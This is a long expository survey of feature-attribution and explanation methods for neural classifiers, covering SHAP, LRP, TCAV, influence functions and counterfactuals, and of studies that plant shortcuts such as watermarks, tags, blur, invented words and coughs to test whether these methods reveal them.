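SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Imagine revealing the input's features one at a time and recording how much each changes the model's expected output. The change can depend on which features came before, so SHAP averages over every possible order. If F is the set of all features and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, feature i gets

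φ_i = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

with the sum over every set S that excludes i. Computing this exactly is rarely feasible for large inputs, so software estimates it. For a linear model with independent features, it reduces to w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), the feature's weight times its difference from the average.

Half of all pictures in the worked example have a watermark, so the average of m is 0.5. With this average as the baseline, the formula gives the watermark a contribution of +1.39 on a marked picture and −1.39 on an unmarked one, so a missing watermark counts as evidence against "dog". Whether the explanation of an unmarked picture reveals the shortcut therefore depends on the baseline as well as on the model.

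The negative score is easy to understand only if the watermark is itself a feature. If the features are pixels and the watermark is always in the same corner, the average picture contains a faint copy of it. An unmarked picture would then get negative scores in that corner, even though nothing is visible there. If the watermark's position varies, the average picture hardly shows it, and the negative scores are small and spread over a large area.

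The features in the example are dependent, because marked pictures usually show dogs. Under Lundberg and Lee's full definition, this dependence gives the watermark a nonzero attribution even when the model ignores it and outputs 2x. Learning that a picture is marked raises its expected content score from 0 to 0.6, and so raises the model's expected output from 0 to 1.2. If the content is already known, learning about the watermark doesn't change the expected output. Averaging the changes from these two orders, 1.2 and 0, gives the watermark an attribution of 0.6, which is a false alarm. Lundberg and Lee also allow users to assume independence as a simplification, and the watermark then correctly gets zero.

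### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units called neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs from the layer before. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it back through these layers until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In the basic rule that Delzer and Bender describe, the relevance of neuron i is

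R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

where j runs over the neurons in the next layer, k runs over all the inputs to neuron j, and z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j. No relevance is gained or lost between layers, so the pixels' scores add up to the model's output.

The worked example amounts to a single neuron. If the rule leaves the constant −1.39 out of the contributions, it divides a typical marked dog's score of 3.38 into 1.42 for content and 1.96 for the watermark. On an unmarked dog, the watermark contributes nothing, so content gets the whole score of 0.61.

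The table compares the attributions for a typical dog (x = 1). LIME here explains the score instead of the probability.

| Method | Marked dog: content | Marked dog: watermark | Unmarked dog: content | Unmarked dog: watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2 | 2.77 | 2 | Not listed |
| Gradient or SmoothGrad | 2 | 2.77 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 2 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| SHAP, average baseline, independent features | 2 | 1.39 | 2 | −1.39 |
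| LRP | 1.42 | 1.96 | 0.61 | 0 |

### Why a heat map shows where but not what

The watermark has its own column in the table, but a heat map only highlights pixels, so the reader has to work out which property of those pixels the model uses. This is easy if a logo lights up in an otherwise dark corner. It is much harder if the logo lies across the dog's face, because the map highlights the face and the model appears to rely on the dog.

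Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put all the birds in a dataset against a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The trained model could tell the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, and the heat maps highlighted the background. That is enough to suspect a shortcut, but a highlighted sky could mean that the model uses the sky's colour, brightness or lack of detail. To find out which, someone would have to change these properties one at a time and rerun the model.

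Blur is especially hard to recognise in an attribution map because it is a relation between neighbouring pixels. If a model relies on a blurred background, even a perfect map can only highlight the background, whose colours, textures and objects could also explain the highlight. Adebayo and colleagues used background blur as one of their planted shortcuts in 2022, and it was hard to detect with attribution methods even when the experimenters knew it was there.

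A shortcut that covers the whole picture can also be too faint to see on an attribution map. Suppose a watermark of 1,000 pixels adds 2.77 points to a model's score for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 pixels). If the attribution is spread evenly, each watermark pixel gets about 0.0028. If the picture's overall lightness adds the same 2.77 points, as it might have with the darkened animals of Clark and colleagues, each pixel gets about 0.00006. The watermark is then about 50 times as bright on the map, even though the model relies on both features equally.

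Heat maps can also show that an area matters without making clear what about it matters. Delzer and Bender describe a classifier that distinguished smiling from unsmiling faces. Every photograph had a watermark in the bottom right corner, usually bolder on the smiling faces. The heat maps highlighted the corner and showed whether it counted for or against the predicted class. A reader would have to compare several photographs with their maps to learn that the model was responding to how bold the watermark was.

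*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) raises two objections to heat maps. First, each map covers only one picture, so a person has to compare many of them to reach a conclusion about a whole class. If a cat's ears are brighter on one map than on another, the user can't tell how much ears matter to the model in general. Second, the user can't choose which concept a map tests.

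### Concepts that the user names

Kim and colleagues proposed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to measure how much a model depends on a concept that the user chooses. It uses activations, the numbers that the neurons in an intermediate layer produce for a given input.

1. The user collects examples of the concept, such as pictures with watermarks, and a set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 concept pictures from a search engine.
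2. TCAV runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing toward the concept.
4. For each picture x of the class being tested, it calculates how the class score h changes when the activations a(x) move slightly in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.
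5. The TCAV score is the fraction of those pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Any set of pictures will produce a vector, even if the vector is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accepted a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5.

If x and m are the activations in the worked example, the watermark's direction is an increase in m. S is then 2.77 for every dog picture, so the TCAV score is 1, even if none of the tested pictures has a watermark. But the user needs marked pictures to define the concept, and has to think of testing for watermarks.

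TCAV can in principle test for properties that are hard to see in a heat map, such as blur, because the user can supply blurred pictures and get a score for blur. This works only if the layer being tested represents blur along a fairly consistent direction. In 2022 tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV performed poorly on blur even when they tested for it explicitly.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x), so it is a poor measure of how heavily the model relies on a concept. If the watermark's weight in the worked example were 0.01 instead of 2.77, the score would still be 1. Users can avoid this problem by also checking the size of S(x).

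The choice of example pictures also matters, because the vector represents whatever distinguishes them from the other pictures, which may not be what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. Similarly, if most of the watermarked examples show dogs and most of the others show cats, the "watermark" vector may partly represent dogs. The test could then wrongly indicate that a model uses watermarks when it ignores them. To prevent this, Delzer and Bender recommend taking the examples with and without the suspected feature from the same class.

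### Influential training examples

A training-example ranking traces a prediction back to the data. One could find out how much a training picture matters by removing it and training the model again, but doing this for every picture would take far too long. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining. If the training algorithm gave a training example slightly more weight, the model's loss (its error measure) on a chosen test example would change at a rate of approximately

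−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the current parameter values. A large negative value means the training example supports the correct answer on the test example, and a large positive value means it works against that answer.

Influence is simple to calculate in the worked example if the model is a logistic regression trained on x and m. For a typical marked dog, the strongest support comes from marked dogs whose content is ambiguous. The model is unsure about these images, so they affect the watermark's weight more than clear cases do. The strongest opposition comes from marked cats that look like dogs. A user who sees both ends of this ranking might notice that all the images have watermarks. But if she sees only the supporting examples, which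 are all dogs, she might conclude that the model has sensibly compared one dog with others.

For a typical unmarked dog, the strongest support comes from other unmarked dogs, so the user needs to start from a marked one. Even then, the ranking shows whole pictures without indicating which part matters. Seeing whole pictures may help with a property such as colour, which is visible when similar pictures appear side by side, but the user has to pick it out from everything else they share.

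### Counterfactual explanations

If D measures the size of a change to the input, a counterfactual method tries to find

the x′ that minimises D(x, x′), subject to the model giving x′ a different label from x.

In the worked example, a marked dog with a content score of 0.5 has a score of 2.38. Removing the watermark lowers the score to −0.39 and changes the label to "cat" while the animal stays the same, which is clear evidence of a shortcut. But removing the watermark changes the label from "dog" to "cat" for only about a third of marked dogs. For the rest of those labelled "dog", the altered picture has to change the animal, with or without changing the watermark. A typical marked dog, for example, still scores 0.61 without its watermark, so the method would also have to make the animal look slightly less like a dog.

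Counterfactuals can also reveal the shortcut in an unmarked picture, because the method can add things as well as remove them. For an unmarked cat with a content score of −0.5, the model's score is −2.39. Adding a watermark raises the model's score to 0.38, which changes its answer to "dog". The method could also get that answer by making the cat look more like a dog, which would mean raising the content score by about 1.2. The user sees one change or the other depending on D. If D counts altered pixels, adding a small logo is probably the smaller change. If D penalises new objects, the method may alter the cat instead, and the user will then see a plausible change to the animal with no sign of the watermark.

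## Tests with shortcuts planted by the experimenters

In the worked example, anyone can check an explanation against the model's formula, but researchers can't do this with a real network. A common alternative is to delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see how far the model's output falls. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, found that this test can be misleading. In one of their examples, a model predicted with certainty that a piece of computer code contained a security flaw. Deleting the 20% of words that a gradient map ranked highest cut the predicted probability to 28%. Deleting the top 20% according to Integrated Gradients had the same effect, although the two methods had picked very different words. But deleting 20% at random cut the probability to 12%. Code with missing words is probably unlike anything in the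 training data, so the output can fall whichever words are deleted.

Planting a shortcut gives researchers a known answer to compare with the explanation:

1. They add a feature, such as a tag, to the training examples of one class.
2. They train a model on the altered data and, in the better studies, a control model on data without the correlation.
3. They verify that the first model depends on the feature and that the control model does not.
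4. They compute explanations and measure how well these match the known answer.

The third step is necessary because a model may ignore a feature in its training data. If this check is unreliable, the known answer is too.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo and colleagues used this design in 2020 with the network that learned to tell birds against the sky from dogs in front of bamboo. Its 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds verified that it had learned the shortcut. They ran 15 attribution methods on 190 pictures and compared every map with two reference masks. The first mask assigns all the attribution to the background. The second weights the first by the map that the same method produces for the background alone.

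They measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Against the first mask, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, with Integrated Gradients the highest. The other two were variants of SmoothGrad. The one that uses the square of the noisy gradients scored 0.06, and the one that uses their variance scored 0.08. Against the second mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with the variance method the highest.

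The second mask is easier to match because it comes from the method under test. A high score mainly shows that the method treats the background similarly with or without an animal in front of it. The experiment also had no control model for the backgrounds, so it could not measure false alarms.

The 97% accuracy also shows only that the network could use the background, not that it ignored the animal. He and colleagues repeated the experiment with planes on a coast and cats in a bedroom, and added more tests of how much the network relied on the background. It gave the expected answer for 97% of pictures like those it had trained on, 90% of empty backgrounds, and 58% of planes and cats without a background. When they swapped the backgrounds, so that cats appeared on the coast, its answer matched the background in about 65% of the pictures and the object in the other 35%.

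A mask that marks only the background as important is therefore not quite correct for this network, but He and colleagues used one. A combination of Integrated Gradients and squared SmoothGrad scored 0.81 against it, while Integrated Gradients alone scored 0.25, partly because it marked the plane as well as the sky. They counted this against Integrated Gradients, but the network does use the object, since it follows the object in a third of the conflicting pictures. The ranking is also nearly the reverse of the one from 2020, when Integrated Gradients came first on a similar mask and squared SmoothGrad came last.

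### Tags, stripes and blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues used more precisely defined shortcuts and added control models. They worked with hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background in a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag onto every image in the pre-puberty class. For each condition, they trained five networks from different random starting points.

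To verify reliance on a feature, they defined a spurious score for each network. They take inputs that lack the feature and that the network does not assign to the class it was planted in. The score is the probability that the network switches to that class when they add the feature:

spurious score = P(answer is j after adding the feature | answer was not j before)

Here j is the class with the planted feature. A network counted as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

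These cut-offs leave out a wide range of models. In the worked example, assuming equal numbers of dogs and cats, the watermark changes the answer to "dog" for about half of the unmarked pictures that the model did not already label "dog". The model's spurious score is therefore 0.50, which is neither normal nor high enough to count as reliance. Even if the watermark were on 95% of dogs and 5% of cats, the score would be only 0.81. The study therefore tested explanations on models that depend almost completely on a shortcut, which should be the easiest to detect.

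Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of the shortcut models and the control models in four ways, using SSIM each time:

- **Known shortcut:** They compared the shortcut model's map of an input that has the feature with an ideal map that marks only the feature. A high score is good.
- **False alarm against the ideal map:** They compared the control model's map of the same input with the same ideal map. A high score is bad, because this model does not use the feature.
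- **False alarm between models:** They compared the two models' maps of an input that has the feature. A high score is again bad.
- **Unknown shortcut:** They compared the two models' maps of an input without the feature. If these look alike, a user who has only ordinary inputs is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

They read scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag. It includes one method not yet described, guided backpropagation, which is a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

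| Task and method | Shortcut model vs ideal map | Control model vs ideal map | Two models, tagged inputs | Two models, untagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hand: SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Hand: Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Hand: guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Knee: gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
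| Knee: SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Knee: Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Knee: guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dogs: gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs: SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs: Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Dogs: guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The first column is evidence that heat maps can reveal a known, visible shortcut. Scores are moderate to high for hands and dogs, but lower for most methods on knees. Guided backpropagation scores best on all three tasks.

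But the scores in the second column are nearly as high. On the dog photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the one that ignored it. The gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better for the control model than for the shortcut model. The largest gap in the table is 0.21, for Integrated Gradients on hands. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned little about whether the model relied on it, especially for dogs.

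The last two columns also give reason to doubt heat maps. In 11 of the 12 rows, the two models' maps are more alike with the tag than without it. They should differ most when the tag is present, because only one of the models uses it.

### Inputs without the tag

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heat maps do not reveal a tag the user does not already know about, but their figures for untagged X-rays do not directly establish this. They say a method is unlikely to alert the user if the two models' maps are very similar. For three of the four methods, however, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to weak on their scale. Only guided backpropagation produced more similar maps, at 0.64 to 0.75.

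The conclusion may still be right, for a different reason. The engineer with the knee X-rays has only one model and one map. She has no control model's map to compare it with, so she could notice a problem only if her map looked wrong by itself, and SSIM doesn't measure that. Getting a control model wouldn't solve her problem either, because she would have to suspect the tag already to check that the control model doesn't use it.

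A low similarity between the two maps may also have a cause other than the tag. Two normal networks that start training from different random weights can produce different maps of the same X-ray. If their maps typically had a similarity of 0.4, the figures in the last column would not be evidence of a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition but did not report how similar the maps of two normal networks were.

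### When the shortcut is hard to see

The results for stripes were similar to those for the tag, but the heat maps were much worse at detecting blur. Even when the experimenters knew about the blur and looked at blurred inputs, the similarity between the shortcut model's map and the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35. In every combination of task and method, the two models' maps of a blurred input resembled each other more than the shortcut model's map resembled the ideal one. Adebayo and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues, who also found attribution methods ineffective for shortcuts that are hard to see.

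A heat map can't show that a background matters because it is blurred, but this limitation doesn't explain these scores. The ideal map just marks the blur's location, so a map could have scored well by highlighting the whole background without identifying the blur, and the methods mostly failed to produce such a map.

The exact figures for blur are uncertain. Another table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for the hand X-ray model that relied on blur. The paper does not define the measure, but the table's label suggests the same comparison with an ideal map. If so, the two tables contradict each other.

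### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on concepts the user names. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors inspect to judge a child's age, such as the finger joints and the wrist. The researchers used these regions as clinical concepts and added the planted features as further concepts. They then compared the concept scores of different models using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

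When the researchers tested specifically for the tag or stripes, TCAV detected the model's reliance on them, but it did not detect reliance on blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps, since its scores correctly indicated that the control models did not use the planted features. When the researchers tested only clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between the shortcut model and the control model, so a user who tested only those concepts would probably not have noticed the shortcut. With so few concepts, however, the test could have missed a small difference.

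They also tried ACE, a variant that uses segments of the images as concepts, so the user doesn't have to think of any. It can find only what the segmentation separates from the rest of the image. Segmentation isolated the tag in 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

They ranked training examples using influence functions. Because influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, they trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and calculated influence on that. For a test image with the planted feature, more of the top-ranked training images also had the feature when the model relied on it than when it didn't. This held for all three features, including blur, which neither the heat maps nor TCAV had reliably detected.

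One standard measure of the ranking's quality is the fraction of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image, since a sound model should learn about pre-puberty hands from other pre-puberty hands. This fraction was higher for the models that relied on a shortcut, because every training image with the planted feature belonged to one class. A user who didn't know about this feature could therefore wrongly take the ranking as evidence that the model was sound.

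### Training a classifier to read the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether explanations of ordinary inputs contain any sign of a shortcut. They replaced the user with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the explained model relies on the shortcut. For each planted feature, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then measured its accuracy on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

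This design provides the baseline that the comparison of heat maps lacked. The classifier learns from many models of each kind, so it can't succeed by relying on a chance difference between two training runs. It has to use something that explanations of shortcut models share.

The best possible second classifier would have an average prediction error, measured in bits, of 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The classifiers were rarely good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported the classifiers' accuracy instead.

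The experiments used dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, with one of three planted features: a small square, a vertical stripe, or random noise across the whole image. The explanations were Integrated Gradients heat maps, a ranking of training examples, and concepts extracted from the network's activations. The table gives the accuracy on images without the planted feature, as a range over the three features. "Affected class" means the class that had the feature in the training data.

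| Explanation | dSprites: affected class | dSprites: other classes | 3dshapes: affected class | 3dshapes: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 0.84–0.90 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Training-example ranking | 0.88–0.94 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Concept extraction | 0.62–0.65 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.56–0.64 |

These results count against the claim that explanations of ordinary inputs contain no information about an unknown shortcut. For 3dshapes, one heat map of an unaffected image was almost always enough to identify a model that relied on the planted feature, even when that feature was noise, which has no particular location. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would have let a person identify such a model.

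The engineer with the knee X-rays could not use this method to find the tag, because training the second classifier requires already knowing the feature. Someone has to plant it in dozens of models and label their explanations. Cardozo and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each feature, so their scores don't show whether a classifier trained to detect reliance on squares would also detect reliance on stripes. If the engineer knew enough to train such a classifier, she could test for the tag directly, without any explanation.

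Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in using SSIM to judge heat maps. They compared artificial maps, either ideal or pure noise, with the known answer. On the known-shortcut measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. Their own score separated the two more clearly, at 0.82 and 0.51. Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM close to zero for random noise, so the index seems to depend heavily on the images and on how researchers scale the maps. This makes it risky to label similarity "moderate" or "high" using a fixed scale.

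### Planted words

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees they had trained to use at most ten words from any one product review, so they knew exactly which words mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

They then tested whether explanations could identify the better random forest in each of the earlier pairs, which had planted features and validation accuracies too close to show which forest was better. A simulated user received explanations of a few validation reviews and marked any planted features in the explanations as untrustworthy. A program then counted each forest's predictions that depended on the marked features and chose the forest with fewer. Across 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than a method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. A third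 method, which takes gradients of an approximation to the classifier, did only slightly better than chance.

The simulated user recognises every planted feature and never distrusts a genuine one. Real users can't do this, so the result shows only that LIME's explanations contained enough information to choose between the forests. The task is also easier than judging a single model, because if an explanation method wrongly highlights a feature equally often for both forests, the errors largely cancel out.

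Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in text for two kinds of neural network, BERT and an LSTM. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They invented new words that appeared nowhere in the original data and used them in three ways:

- **Single word:** One invented word indicates the first class and another indicates the second.
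- **Word in context:** These words indicate the class only if a third invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** Both words are present, and the class depends on which comes first.

The last two resemble shortcuts in real reviews, such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" indicates a negative opinion only in combination with the words after it. For these two shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the invented words into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the networks would be less likely to treat the altered examples as a different kind of input.

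The experimenters made each dataset 20% larger by adding altered examples, then trained networks on the mixed data. These networks had at least 99.7% accuracy on test examples whose labels depended only on the shortcut, compared with 50% for networks trained on the original data. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 points, so a developer looking at those scores would have had little reason to suspect a shortcut.

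They scored each explanation in two ways. The first is precision: if the shortcut contains n words, precision is the share of the n top-ranked words that belong to it. If the shortcut is an ordered pair and an explanation ranks one word first and the other fortieth, its precision is 50%. The second measure is how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find every word of the shortcut, which is 40 here. A developer who read only the top ten words would see one word of the pair, which does not predict the class by itself.

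Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that other researchers had considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT. The results depended heavily on small choices, such as whether to explain the probability or the score behind it, and which baseline to use with Integrated Gradients. For one prediction on a film review, one gradient method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word and LIME ranked it as the least important. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

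Neither score measures false alarms. Bastings and colleagues trained suitable control models, but their protocol uses these only to check accuracy.

### Coughs in happy speech

Sound recordings allow a similar test, in which the planted shortcut occupies a known stretch of time. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, used recordings of speech labelled as happy, angry, sad or neutral. They added a cough at a random point in each happy recording and trained a network on the resulting dataset. Its AUROC for recognising happy speech was 0.943, compared with 0.761 for a network trained and tested on the original recordings.

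Their explanation method works much like LIME, but it silences segments of a tenth of a second and fits a random forest instead of a linear model. It scores each segment by how much it matters to the forest's predictions.

The explanations located the coughs with an average AUROC of 0.92, which means that a segment with a cough had a higher importance than a segment without one about 92% of the time. In the example that Bolaños and colleagues show, the cough was the most important part of the recording for the network trained with coughs. The network trained on the original recordings relied mainly on the word "great", but the explanation also gave the cough some importance. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that this was accurate, because a noise that was rare in training can still affect a network.

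Bolaños and colleagues concluded that these explanations would expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it. They didn't test this with developers, but their conclusion is plausible for coughs. Every happy recording had one, so a developer who listened to the highlighted segments would soon hear a cough and recognise it. A difference in loudness or background noise throughout the recording would be harder to detect, because no segment would stand out.

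In tests on other sounds, the effect of the settings varied with the sound. When the task was to detect the spoken word "little", every version of the method located the word almost perfectly. For sequences of drum hits, replacing segments with noise worked better than silencing them, while silencing worked better for speech, music and dogs in everyday recordings. Bolaños and colleagues also tried the deletion check on the drum sequences. It ranked SHAP best, although SHAP was the worst at locating the drum hits.

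### Differences between kinds of data

He and colleagues compared ten attribution methods across images, text and computer code. In one test, they planted a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture, in a model already trained without it. They saved copies of the model as it learned to respond to the trigger. For each copy, they recorded the probability of the planted answer and the share of the trigger that the explanation included among its most important features. If the explanation reflects the model, the two figures should rise together.

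This partly deals with false alarms, because the earliest copy serves as a control model. A method that highlights the square equally in every copy gets no credit. But the test uses correlation, which ignores the size of the change. An explanation that included 1% of the square at the start and 3% at the end could still get a perfect score.

He and colleagues combined this test with two related ones. LIME and a version of SHAP became less reliable as the pictures became more complex, from handwritten digits to photographs in 200 classes. On text and code, methods that use only the model's outputs generally did worse than those that use its gradients. Integrated Gradients did well on most of the data but poorly on a detector of malicious PDF files, whose inputs listed which features were present or absent. Among image networks with 2 million to 24 million parameters, the size of the network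 made less difference than the kind of data.

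## Why explanations highlight shortcuts that a model ignores

In the 2022 tests by Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps often highlighted a planted tag almost as clearly for control models as for models that relied on it. This can happen if the explanation method responds to anything that stands out in a picture, regardless of what the model has learned. It can also happen if the tag affects the model's calculations without serving as a clue to the label, in which case even an accurate explanation will include it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the heat map for a suitable control model doesn't highlight it.

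### Heat maps from three kinds of model

Clark and colleagues tested this with the cat and dog classifiers they had trained on biased data, balanced data or data without watermarks. The accuracy scores had already shown that only the classifiers trained on biased data exploited the watermark. If heat maps reveal shortcuts, the watermark should be much brighter on the maps for those classifiers than for the others.

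They made a watermarked copy of each of 1,440 test pictures and gave both versions to every model. They then computed heat maps with five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients; Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients; LRP-ε, which adds a small constant to keep the divisions stable; LRP-αβ, which handles supporting and opposing contributions separately; and Deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation.

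For comparison, they ran a Laplace filter, which detects edges, on the same pictures. It adds the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value, so the result is zero where the picture is flat and large at a sharp edge. The filter doesn't use a model, so its output can't reveal anything about one.

They measured how strongly each map highlighted the watermark by its relative importance in the watermarked area, or RIW:

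RIW = average importance of the watermark's pixels / average importance of all pixels

Importance is the absolute value of the attribution, averaged over the three colour channels. An RIW of 1 means that the watermark's pixels are no more important than the rest. The watermark covered 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, so an RIW of 2 means that 12% of the pixels have 24% of the importance. The highest possible RIW is about 8.3.

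The table gives the average RIW for watermarked pictures of dogs.

| Method | Model trained on biased data | Model trained on balanced data | Model trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

Every method highlighted the watermark for every kind of model. On the same pictures without the watermark, the average RIW was between 0.97 and 1.24. The edge filter had an RIW of 1.58 on the watermarked dogs, close to most of the figures for balanced data. The highest figures were for models that had never seen a watermark in training, so a user who took a highlighted watermark as a sign of a shortcut would be most suspicious of the models that could not have learned one.

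### How much the training data matter

Clark and colleagues summarised these differences with R², the share of the variation in a measurement that a factor accounts for. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the model's training data were biased or balanced accounted for only 2% or 3%. They concluded that the methods have almost no ability to distinguish an informative watermark from an uninformative one.

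The 2% to 3% figure covers only those two kinds of model. With the third kind included, training accounts for 8% to 31% of the variation, but most of that comes from the high figures for models that had never seen a watermark. Those high figures would mislead someone looking for shortcuts.

The figure is also small because it includes the pictures without watermarks, on which all the models' maps are much alike. For watermarked dogs alone, by a rough calculation from the published means and standard errors, the difference between biased and balanced training accounts for about 12% of the variation with Integrated Gradients and 21% with LRP-αβ. If one map were drawn at random from each group, the map with the higher RIW would come from the biased group about 70% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 77% with LRP-αβ, compared with 50% by chance. The published figures average over five networks,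 so maps from single networks would probably be harder to tell apart.

The maps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, but a person would have trouble using it. An engineer with only one model would see a watermark that is brighter than its surroundings, no matter which data the model had been trained on.

### Four possible causes

Clark and colleagues considered several reasons why a map might highlight a watermark. If maps highlight it because it is informative, they should do so far more for models trained on biased data than for the others. If the reason is that models have to remove it from the picture, maps should highlight it more for models trained on balanced data than for those that never saw it. If the reason is novelty, maps should highlight it only for models trained without watermarks. If the reason is salience, meaning that the watermark is bright and has sharp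 edges, maps should highlight it for all the models.

Salience fits the results best, although Clark and colleagues accept that informativeness and novelty may also contribute. The need to remove the watermark can't be the main cause, because the models trained on balanced data highlighted the watermark least.

The highlighting may be partly accurate for the models trained without watermarks, since their lower AUROC on the biased test set shows that the unfamiliar watermark affected their outputs. The models trained on balanced data are a better comparison because watermarks barely changed their AUROC. But the watermark could still have affected individual scores even with a stable AUROC, and Clark and colleagues did not report how much each score changed when they added it.

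Clark and colleagues also expected the maps for unmarked pictures to highlight the place where an informative watermark usually appears, because its absence is a clue that the animal is a cat. The maps showed almost nothing there. This is weaker evidence against an informative watermark than it seems, because in the worked example, Integrated Gradients and LRP give a missing watermark a score of zero even though the model relies on it.

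### Inverted colours and altered lightness

Bright pixels are usually stored as large numbers and dark pixels as small ones. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with this reversed, so that 1 was the darkest value and 0 the lightest. The pictures were otherwise identical, and the retrained models were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the watermarked area instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for models trained on biased or balanced data. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges than to the stored values.

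This reversal is partly justified. With reversed colours, the zero baseline of Integrated Gradients is a white picture instead of a black one, so the method measures each pixel's contribution relative to white. A pale watermark hardly differs from white. Still, an engineer who looks only at the map could reach opposite conclusions about two equally biased models because their developers stored colours differently.

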